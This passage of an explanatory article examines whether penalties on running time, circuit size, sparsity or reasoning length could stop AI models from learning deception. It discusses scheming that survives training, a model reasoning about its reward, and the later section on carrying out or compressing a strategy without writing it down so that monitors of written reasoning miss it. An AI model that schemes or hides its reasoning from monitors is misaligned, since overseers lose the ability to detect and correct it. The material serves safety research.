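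To avoid memorization, the penalty has to include program length as well as running time, which brings back the problem of how to weight the two. Penalizing circuit size might avoid this problem. A circuit must contain gates for the whole lookup table, so counting gates penalizes stored information as well as long computations. Hubinger knows of no reason why this balance would favour honest models, but also of no strong reason why it wouldn't.

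His evidence from real networks is double descent. As a network gets larger, its performance on new data may improve, get worse, and then improve again. Performance is especially poor when the network is only just large enough to fit its training data. If size is a good measure of computing time, choosing the fastest model that fits the data would select one of these poorly performing networks.

One proposal is to penalize a network's depth instead of its total size. Hubinger notes that networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so developers may be able to limit depth with little loss of performance. A commenter added that double descent experiments vary width, which barely changes how long a network takes to run if the computation within each layer is done in parallel.

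Shallow networks have less room for a long chain of strategic reasoning within one forward pass. Written reasoning gets around this limit, because the model runs another pass for each new word and can use the earlier words in it. A 50-layer model that writes 1,000 words performs at least 50,000 layers of computation in sequence.

Hubinger concludes that more pressure towards speed would probably make models safer but might make them less competitive. In that case, developers might do better to spend the same effort on another safety measure.

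### Can the smallest circuit be deceptive?

In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon". He meant a goal-directed reasoner that solves the problem only because doing so serves some other goal, and that might stop solving it when circumstances change.

His intuition was that it can't. If a circuit contains complex reasoning that ends in the decision to predict well, a smaller circuit could start from that decision and skip the reasoning. It would solve the problem equally well and could never decide otherwise.

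This argument is hard to turn into a proof because "daemon" and "goal-directed" lack precise definitions, and because the reasoning about goals may be thoroughly entangled with the rest of the circuit. In an extreme case, the circuit could be cryptographically scrambled, so that no efficient procedure could extract a smaller circuit from it, even though one might still exist.

Hubinger later argued that even the smallest circuit may be deceptive. Carauleanu (2021), in *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?*, explains the argument and two ways it could fail. It runs as follows:

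1. For some varied set of tasks, the smallest circuit that performs well on average has to learn. It searches for a model that suits the task at hand and then runs that model.
2. On at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive model.
3. Combine the tasks into a single one that begins by picking one of them at random. A circuit's expected score on the combined task equals its average score on the separate tasks, so the same circuit is still the smallest that reaches the required score.
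4. This circuit therefore runs a deceptive model on some inputs to the combined task, even though it is the smallest circuit for that task.

However, a fast search may not find a fast model. Suppose a search that needs 1,000 gates finds a model that needs 200, while a search that needs 5,000 gates finds one that needs only 100. The first pair totals 1,200 gates and the second 5,100, so the smallest circuit contains the faster search and the slower model. Fast searches probably tend to find models that are simple to describe, some of which may be deceptive.

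The proof uses nothing specific to deception. It would also work for models that make spelling mistakes, as long as the search found such a model on some task. It therefore shows only that a safety guarantee for the outer circuit doesn't automatically cover the models that the circuit finds, not that small circuits tend to be deceptive.

The first premise is also doubtful. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write the solution directly, but a direct solution may still exist, and the smallest circuit might contain that instead of a search. The usual reply is that stored solutions take up more space as the number of tasks grows. A comment on Carauleanu's post gives the example of chess endgames, where the databases take up petabytes but a program that can compute them takes kilobytes.

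This reply is more convincing for circuit size than for running time. Christiano, commenting on the same post, notes that a program can store a huge table and read only the part it needs, while a circuit can't. He agrees that for such programs, using a table is always faster than learning. Hubinger's argument is therefore a stronger objection to penalizing circuit size than to penalizing average running time, but penalizing only running time favors memorization.

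Carauleanu's other doubt is that training might also constrain the inner search. If the loss includes a penalty for time, gradient descent can change the search routine so that it finds faster models. The example with 1,200 and 5,100 gates shows that a penalty on the total may not be enough. Developers might have to penalize the inner model separately, which would require identifying it.

### Training with few connections

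Developers can limit a network's number of connections, though nobody knows how to train it to be the smallest possible circuit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with models trained on Python code. After each AdamW step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually kept fewer entries. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

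They then measured how much of a model each of 20 simple tasks needed. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could perform it to a fixed standard while everything outside that part was held at its average activity. On average, the sparse model needed about one-sixteenth as many connections as a dense model with the same pretraining loss. When they disabled only the part they had found for a task, performance on that task fell severely.

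One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model did this with 9 connections. One neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and an attention head copied this information to the end of the string.

Another model determined how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted from this that very long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Such lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

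Limiting the number of connections removes idle weights more completely than weight decay, which can leave a computation weak but intact. In a sparse model, an idle weight becomes exactly zero once it is no longer among the largest in its matrix. The optimizer still tracks gradients for these zeroed weights, so they can return if they become useful.

If a model has a fixed number of connections, each one used by a hidden strategy would displace a connection that could have helped with the task. But the strategy might need only a few connections of its own if it could reuse the model's ordinary planning ability. Gao and colleagues didn't test whether sparsity makes deception less likely.

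Sparsity may be more useful for finding deception than for preventing it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have individually understandable roles, which is not true of dense models. Researchers could more easily check a model for strategic reasoning if they could separate that reasoning from the model's other skills. But even in sparse models, some neurons take part in several unrelated computations, especially on harder tasks.

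This method takes too much computing power to use on the most capable models, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They suggest training a sparse model to match a dense one on a narrow set of data, such as examples of deception, so that researchers could study the behaviour without making the whole dense model sparse.

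### Networks that choose when to stop

A penalty on running time needs a network whose running time can vary. The 2022 post assumed that ordinary gradients couldn't train a network to choose how many times it runs, but a commenter pointed to an existing method, adaptive computation time. The network runs repeatedly and gives a probability of stopping after each run. If pₙ is the probability that it stops after run n, and yₙ is its output at that point, the final output is

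y = Σ pₙyₙ

and training can minimize

L(y) + δ·Σ n·pₙ

where L is the task loss and δ is the penalty per run. With stopping probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 after one, two and three runs, the average is 2.1 runs. Both terms change smoothly with the probabilities, so gradients can train them.

The post's author saw a possible loophole. A run with a probability of 0.01 could still determine the answer if its output were 100 times larger, so the network could have a short average time while relying on later runs. The commenter thought this might be difficult because all the runs use the same weights, but the author suggested that the network could count its runs. Calculating a separate loss for each output and averaging the losses would close this loophole, because a very large output would then be wrong.

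Penalizing average time also avoids a weakness of a fixed limit. If a model may run up to ten times and an easy problem needs only four runs, the model can use the other six for strategy without penalty. A penalty on the average applies to each of those six runs. A model that already schemes could respond by making its early answers worse, so that training gives it more time.

### Penalties on the length of written reasoning

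In current language models, the amount of computation varies mainly with the amount of text they write. Developers often penalize long reasoning during reinforcement learning because it is slow and expensive. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common form of the reward for a response of l tokens:

reward = 1 − α·l if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

where α is the penalty per token. With α = 0.00002, a correct response of 10,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.8. If 30 of those tokens are strategic reasoning that doesn't help with the answer, leaving them out raises the reward by 0.0006.

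Whether this is enough depends on the other pressures in training. Suppose the reference model includes such reasoning in 1 percent of its responses. At the optimum under a KL penalty, this share falls to 0.55 percent at β = 0.001 but only to 0.99 percent at β = 0.1. Without a KL penalty, the optimum contains no useless text, but training may stop long before reaching it. If correct responses to the same prompt typically differ in length by 1,000 tokens for other reasons, the effect of a 30-token difference is hard to separate from that variation during training.

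A stronger penalty would remove more useless text, but it could also remove useful reasoning. With α = 0.0001, a correct response of 10,000 tokens gets no more reward than a wrong one. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty often lowers performance, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem.

*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that models could give correct answers with 90 percent less reasoning. Its length penalty shortened the output of a 7-billion-parameter model more than that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But a deceptive strategy of a few dozen words could survive such a cut, because the model can remove repetition and unnecessary checks first.

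*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a 2025 post, predicts that a mild length penalty would not remove scheming. In its scenario, a model starts reinforcement learning with a short passage of scheming at the beginning of its reasoning, then gets about as much training as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained without an initial stage of example answers. The post gives a 75 percent probability that the scheming would survive, because training leaves enough slack for it and explores alternatives poorly.

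The post nevertheless lowers its estimate of the chance that the first AI systems able to speed up safety research tenfold will be scheming, from about 25 to 15 percent, mainly because reasoning models learn mostly benign habits from human text. It also argues that good behaviour in short answers should carry over to long reasoning, since the same weights produce both. Developers could therefore train a model to behave well when it has no time to reason, which is a different way of using speed against scheming.

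A commenter disputed part of the evidence, having seen in several environments that one version of OpenAI's o3 reasoned explicitly and at length about what the reward might be. The post's author replied that those environments pressured the model to break rules, and limited the post's claim to regular training environments.

### Does less reasoning mean less deception?

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether a length penalty in training reduces deceptive behaviour. The closest evidence comes from *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026), which varied how long models reasoned before choosing between an honest and a deceptive option. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a colleague's work, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a pay rise.

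The researchers tested open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families. The models either chose immediately or first reasoned for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. They preferred the honest option about 80 percent of the time when they chose immediately. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. By contrast, people in earlier studies that the paper cites tended to become less honest when they had time to deliberate.

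The content of the reasoning doesn't fully explain the effect. Another model tried to predict the choice from the reasoning, with any passage that revealed the decision removed. It was right about 97 percent of the time when the choice was honest, but only 53 percent when it was deceptive, which is close to chance. The reasoning often listed the advantages of both options without arguing for either.

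Deceptive choices were also less stable. Rewording the question, generating a new response or adding noise to the model's activations changed deceptive choices to honest ones much more often than the reverse. Yuan and colleagues suggest that honest answers occupy a larger and more stable region of the model's internal states, and that a model is therefore likely to end up there if it keeps reasoning.

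These results conflict with the idea that deception always takes extra thought. In some of the dilemmas, the deceptive choice was the quick one, and a length penalty might make such choices more common. But recommending that a user stay silent about a colleague's work is very different from planning to deceive developers over a long period. The experiment also varied reasoning length after training, so it doesn't show what a model would learn if trained with a length penalty.

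A direct test could start with the hypothetical model in the 2025 post. Researchers would train copies of it with length penalties of several strengths, including zero, and compare how the copies behave when they have an opportunity to carry out their strategy. Checking only whether the scheming passage disappears from the text would not be enough.

### Strategy that moves out of the text

A length penalty applies to the tokens a model writes but not to the large amount of computation within each forward pass. A model can therefore shorten its reasoning either by dropping a deceptive strategy or by carrying it out without writing it down, and both raise the reward equally. It might also shorten the strategy to a phrase that means nothing to a human reader.

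According to the 2025 post, dangerous scheming probably needs more sequential steps than one forward pass allows. If so, a model would have to write down at least part of its strategy, and a length penalty would somewhat discourage that. Models become less likely to need to write their strategy down as they get better at reasoning internally. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

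Reading a model's written reasoning is also one of the main ways to detect deception. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors given a model's reasoning detect misbehaviour better than monitors given only its actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. A length penalty could therefore make a scheming model harder to catch even if it did not change the scheming.
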